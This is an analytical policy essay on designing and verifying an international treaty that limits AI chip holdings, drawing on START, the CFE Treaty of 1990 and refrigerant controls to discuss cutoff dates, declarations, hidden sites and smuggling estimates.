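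Surprise would help because companies can't rush to beat a limit they haven't heard of. A single government can sometimes surprise them with an export rule, although the rentals of November 2026 show how much companies can guess from a bill, an agency review and the news. Two rival governments negotiating a treaty would find it harder to keep the limit secret, and either could tell its own companies to buy before the public announcement.

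A standstill could begin when talks open instead of at signature. China did something similar for refrigerants. In January 2022 it stopped new production capacity for five common HFCs, two years before the Kigali Amendment required it to freeze production, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. But by then two of the three baseline years were over and much of the capacity already existed. The freeze also exempted projects whose environmental assessments officials had already approved (IGSD, *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs*). A similar exemption for chips would encourage companies to collect data centre permits and power contracts before the standstill. Buyers could also stock up while the standstill itself is being negotiated.

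Averaging holdings over several years weakens the incentive to buy before the deadline only if those years are mostly over when buyers learn of them. Otherwise it can prolong the buying, as Kigali's three baseline years did. Exploiting such an average would cost a chip buyer less than it cost the refrigerant makers, who had to keep selling at a loss for three years, because a chip bought at the start counts in every month that follows and can earn money during that time.

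The treaty could also count only chips that are installed and running on the cutoff date. A buyer would then need a building, electricity and cooling as well as chips, which would raise the cost of a last-minute purchase. But if chips take three to six months to go from sale to operation, this rule would also exclude 2.1 million to 3.8 million of A's 10 million H100-equivalents, most of which A would have bought anyway. It would also favour countries with spare power and give others a reason to install chips hastily and badly. It would not affect rentals, because rented chips are already running.

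Finally, drafters could give late purchases less credit. Suppose a chip bought a year or more before the cutoff date is fully exempt, one bought six months before is half exempt, and one bought on the day isn't exempt at all. Buying early would then stop being worthwhile about seven and a half months before the cutoff for the buyer who expects an exemption with 60 percent probability. A would get an exemption for about 6.4 million of its 10 million H100-equivalents, the same number as under a twelve-month average of its holdings. The advantage over an average is that drafters can choose a harsher schedule for the final months. However, buyers who know the schedule can buy earlier, and they have a reason to forge purchase dates. Inspectors would need chipmakers' delivery records to check those dates.

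### If the talks collapse

Announcing talks on a limit could leave the world with more chips than if nobody had proposed one. Suppose governments announce talks without naming a cutoff date, and in the next six months A buys what it would normally have bought in nine. It then holds 20.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 16.1 million. If B does the same, it holds 2 million instead of 1.6 million. If the talks then fail, no treaty limits the extra chips.

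The damage might be temporary, since A could stop buying for three months and return to its old path. The damage would last longer if chipmakers had built new factories to meet the rush, as the refrigerant makers did, or if each government took the other's purchases as a sign of bad faith.

The closest real case is a US rule from January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which capped chip imports for most countries. Each country in its middle group could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents until 2027, with exceptions for approved companies and small orders. The government allowed about four months before enforcement, but the Trump administration revoked the rule shortly before that period ended. Steptoe notes that Chinese firms have ordered early to get ahead of export controls, but gives no figures for what middle-group countries bought during those four months.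 It remains unclear whether anyone built up a larger stock because of the caps.

The risk that talks will collapse is another reason to announce a past cutoff date along with them. If buyers believe the date will hold, they have no exemption to gain by hurrying, so if the talks fail, chip stocks will be close to what they would have been without them. A government that expects the talks to fail may still buy more chips to keep up with its rival, and no cutoff date can prevent that.

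## What a declaration of existing chips must contain

Each party must declare the chips it held on the agreed cutoff date. The most detailed model for such a declaration is the register of larger clusters in Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Governments have 120 days to submit the register and must then update it at least every 90 days. It gives the location, type and quantity of the chips in each cluster, their interconnects (the links that let chips work together), and serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available. The draft doesn't cap holdings, so a declaration under a treaty that does would need a somewhat different form.

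START offers a model for declarations between rivals. In a memorandum attached to the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union listed their long-range nuclear weapons.

### The smallest cluster worth declaring

Under the draft, a government must declare any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same group if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or sit in servers that exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Three servers with eight H100s each must therefore be declared if they are in the same building. The memory limit covers slow chips that can hold large models. An H20 has at least 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them exceed the limit of 1,280 gigabytes, even though they have only about as much computing power as two H100s.

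Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 partly because of the draft's limits on training, which ban runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared cluster of that size couldn't do much forbidden training. They also cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few individuals would have to declare anything. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce. According to the draft's commentary, data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, while clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The commentary leaves open a reduction to 8.

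Under a stock limit, the number of uncounted chips matters. If 1 percent of country A's 10 million H100-equivalents sat in groups too small to declare, A would have 100,000 uncounted, a tenth of country B's entire stock. Some owners would fall below the threshold without intending to avoid it. A retailer with 15 H100-equivalents in each of 1,000 shops would hold 15,000 and declare none. The draft forbids governments to split up clusters to avoid declaring them, but that ban would not cover this retailer, because its chips were never in a cluster. A treaty that caps holdings should therefore also apply the threshold to each owner's total across all sites.

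### Owner, operator, host and user

A chip's owner, the operator of its data centre, the country that hosts it and the customer who uses it can all be different. The draft requires people and organisations with large enough clusters to report them to their own government, which then submits the register. Each government is responsible for clusters "within their jurisdiction", which could mean only clusters on its territory or also its companies' clusters abroad. It probably means territory, because the same article requires governments to give inspectors physical access. But the register's required fields don't include the owner or the user, so it could be hard to tell whether two governments had declared the same chips.

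START largely avoided this problem because each side promised not to base weapons covered by the treaty outside its own territory, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty*. The American missile submarines that operated from Holy Loch in Scotland were an awkward case. The United States listed them under a missile facility in Charleston, South Carolina, and maintained that its operations in Scotland didn't count as "basing", according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. A chip treaty would face this problem far more often, because cloud companies routinely put chips in other countries.

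Suppose a cloud company from country A owns 40,000 B300s, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. It keeps them in a data centre in country B and rents them all to an AI developer in country C. If the treaty doesn't specify who declares them, the three governments could produce any of these totals, in H100-equivalents:

| Rule that each government follows | A declares | B declares | C declares | Total |
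|---|---|---|---|---|
| All declare chips on their territory | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| All declare chips their companies own | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| A goes by ownership, B by location, C by use | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| A goes by location, B and C by ownership | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Governments could have reasons to make both mistakes. If a bigger baseline brings a bigger allowance, all three will want to claim the chips, but once a cap applies, each will want them counted as someone else's. The treaty should therefore use the same rule for the baseline and every later count. Otherwise B could include the chips in its baseline, raising it from 1 million to 1.1 million, and later assign them to A.

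The host government should probably make the declaration, since it can let inspectors into the building and order the operator to switch the chips off. The declaration should also name the chips' owner and user, so that their governments can check the entry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes US reporting rules of the time, which used both location and ownership. Companies had to tell the government about large data centres in the United States and about large foreign computing jobs on data centres that US companies owned.

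A rule that host countries declare the chips on their territory would miss chips in countries outside the treaty, so the owner's government should declare those. Drafters can decide separately whose limit applies when a company from country A keeps chips in country B and both countries are in the treaty. If the chips count against B's limit, A's companies could get around A's limit by building in B, and B might object to foreign chips using up its limit. If they count against A's limit, B could benefit from a large stock on its territory that its own limit doesn't cover, and could seize the chips if the treaty collapsed.

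### A sample entry

With B as the declaring government, the entry for this data centre might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Does the draft require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Date described | 1 March | No |
| Location | Name and coordinates of the data centre | Location only |
| Type and quantity | 40,000 Nvidia B300s | Yes |
| Capacity | 100,000 H100-equivalents | No |
| Identifiers | Attached list of 40,000 serial numbers | Where available |
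| Interconnects | One network linking all the chips | Yes |
| Owner | Cloud company, country A | No |
| Operator | Data centre company, country B | No |
| User | AI developer, country C, two-year lease | No |
| Status | 38,000 installed, 2,000 in storage | No |

Information about interconnects matters more for limits on training than for a limit on the number of chips held, but inspectors would still need it to tell whether several small groups of chips form one cluster. The operator can't name every customer who rents a chip for an hour, so the form could ask only for customers with leases of 90 days or more. Listing stored chips separately lets the parties agree on the facts even if they disagree about whether those chips should count toward the limit.

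START's memorandum was much more detailed, covering missiles, launchers, heavy bombers, support equipment and related facilities, as well as the weapons' technical characteristics. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* required coordinates to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, which narrows a location to within about two kilometres. It also required photographs of each type of weapon and scale diagrams of the sites open to inspection.

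The memorandum also had a rule for missing data. "NONE" meant that a party had no such item, a dash meant that the category didn't apply to it, and a blank meant that the data didn't exist yet but the party would supply them later. A chip register would need a similar rule, because an empty serial number field could mean that the chips have no serial numbers, that nobody recorded them, or that the owner refused to give them.

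START also required both sides to declare some exempt items. Its limits on bombers used as ground trainers and on weapons kept as static displays applied only to those established after signature, but both sides still had to list existing ones. Exempt chips belong in the register for the same reason. If A left out its legacy chips, inspectors who later found an unlisted chip couldn't tell whether it was exempt or smuggled.

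Chip declarations could also include trade figures. *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, requires each country to declare how much of certain industrial chemicals it produced, imported and exported, and to break down its trade by partner country. If country A declared exporting 40,000 B300 chips to country B, but B declared importing only 30,000 from A, both would have to explain the difference.

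### The day it describes and the day it is due

The data in START's memorandum described each side's forces on 1 September 1990. The negotiators chose that date later in 1990, to give each side time to study the other's data before they signed in July 1991. By the signing, the Soviet Union had eliminated 12 launchers on one submarine, but they stayed on the list because they had existed on the chosen date. The US State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* then required new data on forces as of the day the treaty took effect, within 30 days of that day.

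An eleven-month-old list was good enough for negotiating over missiles, but eleven months before signature, country A would have had only 4.2 million of the 10 million H100-equivalents it had at signature. Exchanging lists early could still reveal disagreements about how to count, but an early list couldn't provide the baseline unless the cutoff date was equally early.

A declaration of the chips held on a fixed day stays accurate as a baseline while officials prepare it, but every site must use the same day. If one site counts on 1 March and another on 15 March, chips that move between them in those two weeks could appear on both lists or on neither. Some chips will still be in transit on the chosen day. START required each side to list a mobile missile in transit under its destination, and the same rule would work for chips moving between data centres.

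The draft's commentary also has a staged timetable that starts with the largest clusters:

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10^24 operations at the minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Two years | Two years |

The deadlines closely match the time the smallest cluster in each group would need to reach the training size that the draft bans. A stock limit doesn't depend on training times, but starting with the largest sites would still make sense because they hold most of the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that staging the deadlines gives governments more opportunity to hide chips.

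The two-year deadline also conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to find and register every covered cluster. One solution would be to require every owner to report by day 100 and every government to submit those reports by day 120. Authorities would then have until the end of the second year to find small clusters that owners hadn't reported.

Some declarations could begin before the treaty takes effect. The Americans and Soviets agreed to exchange site diagrams within 30 days of signing START, and they applied the relevant rules provisionally for up to a year, which they could agree to extend. A chip treaty could do the same during an interim standstill.

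### Updates and corrections

START required a complete update every six months and a notice of each change within five days. A party that moved an undeployed missile had to report this within 48 hours of the missile's arrival. If a party lost a weapon in an accident, it had to give the approximate place, the assumed date and any known circumstances. The two governments sent these notices through dedicated centres that were in direct contact and had to acknowledge each notice within an hour.

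Full updates under the draft chip treaty are too infrequent for a fast-growing stock. A stock that grows 2.6-fold a year increases by 27 percent in 90 days, which for A would be 2.7 million H100-equivalents. But the draft requires 14 days' notice and official approval before anyone transfers AI chips, so the treaty's technical body could keep a running total between updates.

Reporting each chip replacement separately, as START required for missiles, would be impractical. If 5 percent of a stock of 10 million chips failed each year, the owners would have to replace about 1,400 a day. They could instead report routine replacements in monthly batches and give advance notice only of large moves.

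Declarations will also contain mistakes. American officials found that START's memorandum had swapped the names of two Soviet bombers, which was easy to correct. More importantly, neither side accepted the other's figures by signing the memorandum, except where it specifically noted agreement, so either side could challenge a number later.

Corrections to a chip baseline would be more contentious because they could be worth a lot of money. Suppose A announces six months after its declaration that it has found another 300,000 legacy chips. If the treaty exempts them, A has a reason to keep reporting new chips as legacy ones. If the treaty counts them as new, a company that made an honest mistake has a reason to hide the chips. A reasonable compromise would be to accept additions until the first 90-day update if the owner has purchase records from before the cutoff date, and to treat anything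 declared later as new.

### Who may see it

A complete register would show an enemy which buildings to attack and a competitor how much computing power each company has. The draft requires its technical body to protect commercial and security secrets, but also to pass everything it receives, including the registers, to the United States and China without filtering it. The two countries would use this information to verify compliance themselves. Other governments would have no right to the unfiltered information, although the treaty's Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could share sensitive information with some of them.

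This would be hard for other countries to accept. If B were one of them, it would reveal the location of every large data centre on its territory to two more powerful countries and might see nothing in return. A compromise would be to give only the inspectorate the full entries, including serial numbers and customers' names. For each site, other governments would see the quantity and type of chips, the region, and the home countries of the owner and user. The United States and China might reject this, because each would have to trust the inspectorate to notice if the other was cheating.

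Military and intelligence agencies would be especially reluctant to declare their chips. The draft allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites but doesn't exempt those sites from the register. Its commentary concedes that treating them differently could weaken support for the treaty if governments thought it unfair.

START allowed each side to publish most of the 1990 data but not the coordinates and site diagrams it had received from the other. Data published later were much less detailed. A State Department fact sheet, *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*, attributes 3,909 warheads to Russia and 5,576 to the United States on 1 January 2009 but gives no information about individual sites.

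A chip treaty could also limit publication to national totals. Even a national breakdown by chip type might reveal too much. If one company owned all of a country's TPUs, its competitors could learn exactly how many it had from the published TPU figure. A single total in H100-equivalents would usually avoid this and still let the public compare each country's declared holdings with its limit.

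## The 1990 exchange of weapons data in Europe

In November 1990, eight months before the signing of START, 22 countries from NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Each country gave the others a list of its weapons, and after corrections the lists totaled almost 195,000 weapons. Western governments soon disputed the longest list, the Soviet Union's, and no country ratified the treaty until the dispute was settled.

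### How the lists determined each country's cuts

The treaty limited five kinds of weapon: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery with a calibre of at least 100 millimetres, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. It applied only to land between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks there, for example, and divided that allowance among its members. The Soviet Union's share was 13,150.

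Each country had to reduce its weapons by the number it had in the area at signature minus its share. It had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy that many weapons or make them militarily unusable. The table shows the Soviet figures, as corrected in February 1991, from Koulik and Kokoski's *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (1991). The last column comes from a Soviet declaration in *CFE Statements* and covers January 1989 to the day of signature.

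| Weapon | Declared in the area | Soviet limit | Duty to reduce | Moved east of the Urals before signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,725 | 13,150 | 7,575 | 16,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 29,890 | 20,000 | 9,890 | 15,900 |
| Artillery | 13,938 | 13,175 | 763 | 25,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,611 | 5,150 | 1,461 | No figure |
| Attack helicopters | 1,481 | 1,500 | 0 | No figure |

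Because the limits were fixed, each weapon that left the area before 19 November lowered the required reduction by one. A tank that crossed the Urals on 20 November still counted. The Soviet Union had to reduce its holdings by 19,689 weapons. If the 57,300 weapons in the last column had stayed in the area, the required reduction would have been about 77,000, including 25,763 artillery pieces instead of 763.

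US officials had predicted that the treaty would make the Soviet Union destroy about 100,000 weapons, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991). The committee said the transfers happened partly because the Soviet Union was already cutting its forces and had agreed to withdraw from several Eastern European countries, and partly because its military wanted to avoid destroying equipment. The figures don't show how many weapons were moved to avoid destruction. Of the 16,400 tanks, 8,000 went to army units in the east and 8,400 went into storage.

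The transfers broke no rule. Koulik and Kokoski report that the United States did something similar on a smaller scale, giving about 14 percent of its tanks to Egypt and several other countries. It would have had to destroy those tanks if they had stayed in Europe.

### Why the Soviet and American counts differed

Even after allowing for the transfers, US intelligence thought the Soviet list was too short. According to additional views printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, apparently by Senator Jesse Helms, analysts first thought the Soviet Union had left out 35,000 to 40,000 weapons. They lowered the figure to about 18,000 after re-examining the evidence from 1990.

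Helms wrote that the evidence was conclusive for about 4,000 of these. The testimony he quotes from James Woolsey, the chief US negotiator, is less precise. Woolsey mentioned about 800 aircraft, about 800 ground weapons and others "in the very low thousands" that the Soviet Union might have removed or destroyed too late. The acting head of the CIA testified that some weapons being moved east reached their destinations a month or so after signature.

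Helms called this deliberate fraud, which is possible, but Koulik and Kokoski mention other explanations. Some officials thought the Soviet military had planned to meet the declared figures but failed to move everything in time. Others suspected that commanders had falsified reports to hide the delay. The United States had also written most of the reporting rules, and the other countries agreed to them only in the last few days before signing. Germany and several other European countries had to correct large mistakes of their own.

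The American estimate was also flawed. Officials said it came from surveillance in late November, but it turned out to be older. The Soviet Union had been moving an average of about 2,500 weapons east each month, so even a two-month-old estimate could have been wrong by thousands.

Adding 18,000 weapons to the Soviet count, as Helms wanted, would have nearly doubled the Soviet obligation. Most US officials calculated the obligation from the Soviet declaration instead, and Helms suspected that they wanted to avoid another difficult negotiation. As a condition of its approval, the committee required the government to keep asking about the discrepancy and to seek further cuts if the president concluded that any country had held more than it declared.

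The Soviet list also named only 895 units and sites to inspect, while NATO had expected about 1,600 and US officials more than 1,900, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. During the first 120 days, each country had to accept inspections equal to 20 percent of the number it declared, according to *Inspections and Verification*, another part of the Senate committee's report. The Soviet Union would therefore have faced 179 inspections based on its own list, compared with 320 based on NATO's estimate.

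The Soviet Union had explanations for the low number of sites. Negotiators had agreed not to count 120 units in Eastern Europe that no longer had any of the weapons the treaty limited. Soviet officials said that withdrawals had emptied another 80 sites, and they seemed to have removed such weapons from 360 chemical and communications units. Together these would account for 560 of the roughly 700 missing sites. NATO officials also complained that the Soviet Union had listed large bases as single sites, which would make them hard to inspect within the 48 hours the treaty allowed.

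### Army divisions that moved to the navy

The dispute that stopped ratification involved fewer weapons. The Soviet Union had transferred three army divisions to its coastal defence forces, which were part of the navy. It argued that their weapons were exempt because the countries had agreed at the outset not to negotiate about naval forces. It made similar claims for its naval infantry, the troops guarding its nuclear missiles and its civil defence units. These forces had 5,457 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces in the area, equal to about 7.5 percent of all the weapons the Soviet Union had declared.

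A senior Soviet general said that the transfers to coastal defence had begun in 1987, before the negotiations, in response to NATO's strength at sea. The other 21 countries, including the Soviet Union's allies, replied that the treaty listed its exceptions and that naval units on land weren't among them. In May 1991 President Gorbachev sent the chief of the general staff to Washington with orders not to come home without a solution, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*.

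The two foreign ministers reached a settlement on 1 June, and all 22 countries accepted it on 14 June. The Soviet Union could keep the disputed weapons in the navy, but it had to remove an equal number of weapons from the area to stay within its existing limits. This meant removing an additional 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, or 3,738 weapons in all. It could move about 40 percent of them east of the Urals, provided it destroyed or converted an equal number of weapons there. It could also exempt 753 of the armoured vehicles by removing some seats and welding in ammunition racks, so they could no longer carry a full infantry squad.

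The troops guarding nuclear missiles could keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the limits. All other weapons of the five kinds on land in the area would count towards the limits, whichever organisation held them, unless the treaty or a related agreement specifically exempted them. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* calls this rule in many ways the most important part of the settlement. The drafters chose wording that let each side keep its own interpretation of the original treaty.

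The Soviet Union made a separate political pledge to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. That was about a quarter of the number it had moved there. It also promised not to store the transferred weapons in sets that would let whole army units return quickly.

### The inspections of 1992

The treaty took effect provisionally in July 1992, 20 months after signature. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and 29 countries were carrying out the treaty, according to *The Treaty and the Mission*. The first 120 days were for checking the baseline. Inspectors visited declared sites, and governments could not refuse these visits. Inspectors could also ask to see an undeclared place, but the government could refuse if it gave reasonable assurances that no weapons limited by the treaty were there. The naval units were subject only to this second kind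 of inspection.

Inspectors argued with Russian officials about how much of a military base belonged to a "declared site". *Declared Site Access* describes one such argument, in which the American officer Jan Karcz told the Russian side that its new definition contradicted the negotiating record. The same problem came up repeatedly during the baseline inspections. Inspectors could record such a disagreement as an "ambiguity" in their report, and the host could add a reply.

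These visits could check what each country held in 1992, but they came too late to show what had been in the area on 19 November 1990. Helms thought all 18,000 of the allegedly undeclared weapons had gone east within months of the treaty's signing. Even so, by the end of 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 52,000 weapons and carried out thousands of inspections.

A 20-month wait would cause more trouble with chips. Without a standstill, country A's stock would grow nearly fivefold before inspectors arrived, and the inspectors would have to work out from records which 10 million H100-equivalents it held at signature.

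### Chips abroad and chips under another name

A chip treaty would have a gap like the one beyond the Urals if some countries stayed out. Suppose A has 10 million H100-equivalents and the treaty caps it at 5 million, with no exemption for old chips. A would have to give up 5 million. But if only chips on A's territory count and its companies first send 3 million to a country outside the treaty, A would have to give up just 2 million. Moving tanks to Siberia made a surprise attack in Europe harder, but A's companies could keep using the chips they had moved over the internet.

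Even if A has to declare chips its companies own outside the treaty area, a company could sell chips to a foreign firm and rent them back. Each party should therefore also declare any chips that left its territory or its companies' ownership in, say, the two years before the cutoff date, and name the new owner and location. The 1990 treaty didn't require countries to declare what they had already moved out, although the Soviet foreign minister sent his American counterpart figures on the transfers about a month before it was signed.

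If the treaty exempts legacy chips, the incentive reverses, and A gains by bringing chips home before the count. CFE offers a possible remedy. The senior US official responsible for verification thought that a country's duty depended on its holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever were higher. If so, a country would have gained nothing by moving weapons out between the two dates. Drafters could base an exemption on the lower of the two counts instead. Then, if a standstill applied between the counts, A would get no exemption for chips it borrowed for the first and returned before the second.

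Governments could also relabel chips, as the Soviet Union did with its army divisions. If A assigned 7.5 percent of its stock to its defence ministry and claimed that military chips were exempt, the count would omit 750,000 H100-equivalents, equal to three quarters of B's stock. Calling chips "scientific" or transferring them to a state-owned company might work just as well. The rule from June 1991 would prevent this if drafters applied it to chips from the start. All chips of the listed types would count, whoever held them and whatever their use, and any exemption would be capped at a fixed number, like the one for 1,701 personnel carriers.

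Drafters should be wary of exempting modified chips. Welding racks into a vehicle leaves visible evidence, but an owner might be able to reverse a software restriction on a chip without anyone noticing.

### Making an estimate first

The American experience suggests that each government should estimate the others' holdings, as of the date their declarations cover, before it sees those declarations. The United States halved its estimate of the missing weapons after receiving the Soviet list. Better evidence may well have justified the change, but outsiders could suspect that officials had lowered the estimate to save the treaty. A written estimate from before the exchange would make that suspicion easier to test.

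A trial exchange would also help. In April 1990, negotiators informally compared their artillery figures, the only category they had defined by then, and nobody reported a conflict with their own data. They agreed on the other definitions too late to test them. Chip negotiators could start with a single model, such as Nvidia's B300, and find out whether they count chips in storage or on lease in the same way. They should also not base the number of inspections only on the number of declared sites, because a party that leaves out sites would then face fewer inspections.

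### Where the comparison breaks down

Armies are easier to count than data centres in several ways. Governments owned the tanks, and most Soviet combat units had standard amounts of equipment, so an inspector who knew a regiment's type knew roughly how many tanks to expect. Data centres have no standard amount of equipment. A cloud company can also rent the same chip to a laboratory in the morning and a bank in the afternoon, so a count by user could be out of date within hours.

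Chips are also easier to move without anyone noticing. The Soviet Union needed nearly two years to move its 57,300 weapons, many of which stood in the open in Siberia, where satellites could count them. Servers fit inside ordinary cargo planes and look like other freight. A company can also move its computing work to another country by sending only the data.

Private ownership makes the first count harder because a government must ask companies what they have, and some may not answer truthfully. But it provides a check the United States lacked in 1990. A few designers sell most of the world's AI chips, and their delivery records could show what a country's companies had bought, even if the country declared less.

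## Checking that a declaration is complete

A declaration is correct if the chips on it exist and match their descriptions, and complete if no chips are missing from it. Inspectors can check correctness by sampling. If 1 percent of the chips that country A lists don't exist, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether A lists 100,000 chips or 10 million. Completeness is harder to check because nobody has a list of undeclared chips to sample from. Inspectors could visit every declared data centre and find every listed chip in its place, but still not know that A has more chips in an undeclared warehouse.

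They can still calculate how many chips A ought to have, and they can search for places where more might be.

### Comparing the declaration with production and trade records

The calculation rests on a simple identity:

chips made or imported − exports − losses − certified destruction = declared holdings + unexplained remainder

If the remainder is positive, the records show more chips than A declared. Here is an invented example for A, in millions of H100-equivalents:

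| Item | Quantity | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Made in A or imported | 12.0 | ±0.48 (4%) |
| Exported | 1.2 | ±0.12 (10%) |
| Lost, or scrapped without a certificate | 0.3 | ±0.09 (30%) |
| Destroyed in front of inspectors | 0.5 | None |
| Expected holdings | 10.0 | ±0.50 (5%) |

Independent errors partly cancel out, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.5 million. If A declares exactly 10 million chips, the remainder is zero, but A could still have 10.5 million. The undeclared 500,000 would equal half of country B's stock. In about half an hour, they could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the size that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans. A government that knows how large the error is could deliberately hide about that many chips.

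Most of the error comes from the first row. Halving that row's error would reduce the total to about 280,000, whereas perfect records of exports and losses would still leave 480,000. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on chipmakers' delivery records. For losses, Scher and colleagues' rule is that broken chips count as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, so A couldn't explain a shortfall by saying that the chips had failed and been thrown away.

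A delivery record that is three weeks off can also produce the whole error by itself, because A's stock grows by 5 percent in about 19 days. Chipmakers usually record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer. That customer may be a company that assembles servers, and the final owner gets the chips later, as Epoch AI notes.

Public estimates are much less precise than the figures in the example. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Amazon's stock of Trainium2 chips at 2 million to 3 million and reports that analysts' estimates of Huawei's 2024 output of Ascend 910B chips ranged from 200,000 to 450,000. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its world total, which was about 1 million H100-equivalents (5 percent) too high because it hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners. Inspectors with access to invoices should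 do better, but Huawei's invoices would come from a company whose government had a stake in the result.

The same subtraction can be done for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference of about 50,000 doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none of them to China.

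### Searching for hidden sites

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They argue that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips will become infeasible first. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort, and governments that lose track of new chips can stop production at a handful of factories. Both measures still work when a small cluster is enough to break the rules, but a small hidden site is harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check.

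Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips have a known owner. These numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents, so they probably measure capacity rather than individual chips. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these, which would leave about a million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit isn't strict, because a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown building. Epoch AI has identified the data centres for only 15 percent of the 20.2 million, although it looked only for large data centres.

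Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that large needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because millions of businesses use as much power as a site with 100 H100-equivalents.

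The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide sites. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a government making a serious effort could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect a combination of methods to locate most chips quickly. Chip designers and server makers would hand over sales records for the past few years, which would reveal buyers who failed to report their chips. Inspectors would visit suspicious buildings and places with unusually high electricity use, including aluminium smelters. Technicians and suppliers would give interviews, and whistleblowers would have a protected way to report hidden chips. Scher and colleagues rate sales records and whistleblowers as very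 useful for checking another country's clusters of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The methods in the draft treaty could find 95 percent of A's chips and still miss 500,000. Scher and colleagues themselves call it a significant challenge to show that a government isn't running a secret project, especially if that government undermines the search in its own country.

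Koopmanschap and Barten mainly consider how small a cluster inspectors can find, but under a stock limit the total number of hidden chips also matters. To hide 500,000 H100-equivalents in clusters of 5,000, A would need 100 sites, each with staff, suppliers and an electricity connection. If each site had a 2 percent chance of being exposed in a given year, the chance of at least one exposure that year would be 87 percent. The 2 percent is invented, and having one security service guard all the sites might lower the risk. But a single discovery could expose many other sites, because inspectors would be able to trace the chips' serial numbers to the orders they came from.

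Rewards could make exposure more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2011, and their information helped it collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). That report, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends a similar scheme for chip exports. A reward would do less in a country where informants risked prison, unless the inspectorate could also get them out of the country.

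The search for undeclared chips would be most urgent when the treaty begins. If governments tracked every new chip from then on, hidden sites couldn't replace their chips, which would gradually fail or become obsolete. But those chips could still matter a great deal for several years.

### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggled chips are the most likely large omission from a real declaration. US export rules have barred sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, so buyers there have obtained them through intermediaries in other countries. CNAS estimated how many smuggled chips reached China in 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended that estimate to 2025. Epoch AI made its own estimate for both years. The table, based on Epoch AI's comparison, gives the central figures in thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

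| | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103 (13–599) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312 (176–565) | 452 (194–1,300) |
| Epoch AI | 159 (64–419) | 480 (189–1,289) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The central estimates differ partly because of different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that more of the 2024 chips were H100s and H200s, and fewer were older A100s, than CNAS does. It also assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwell generation. The estimates differ less in the number of chips than in computing capacity, with cumulative totals of 378,000 chips for ChinaTalk and 466,000 for Epoch AI.

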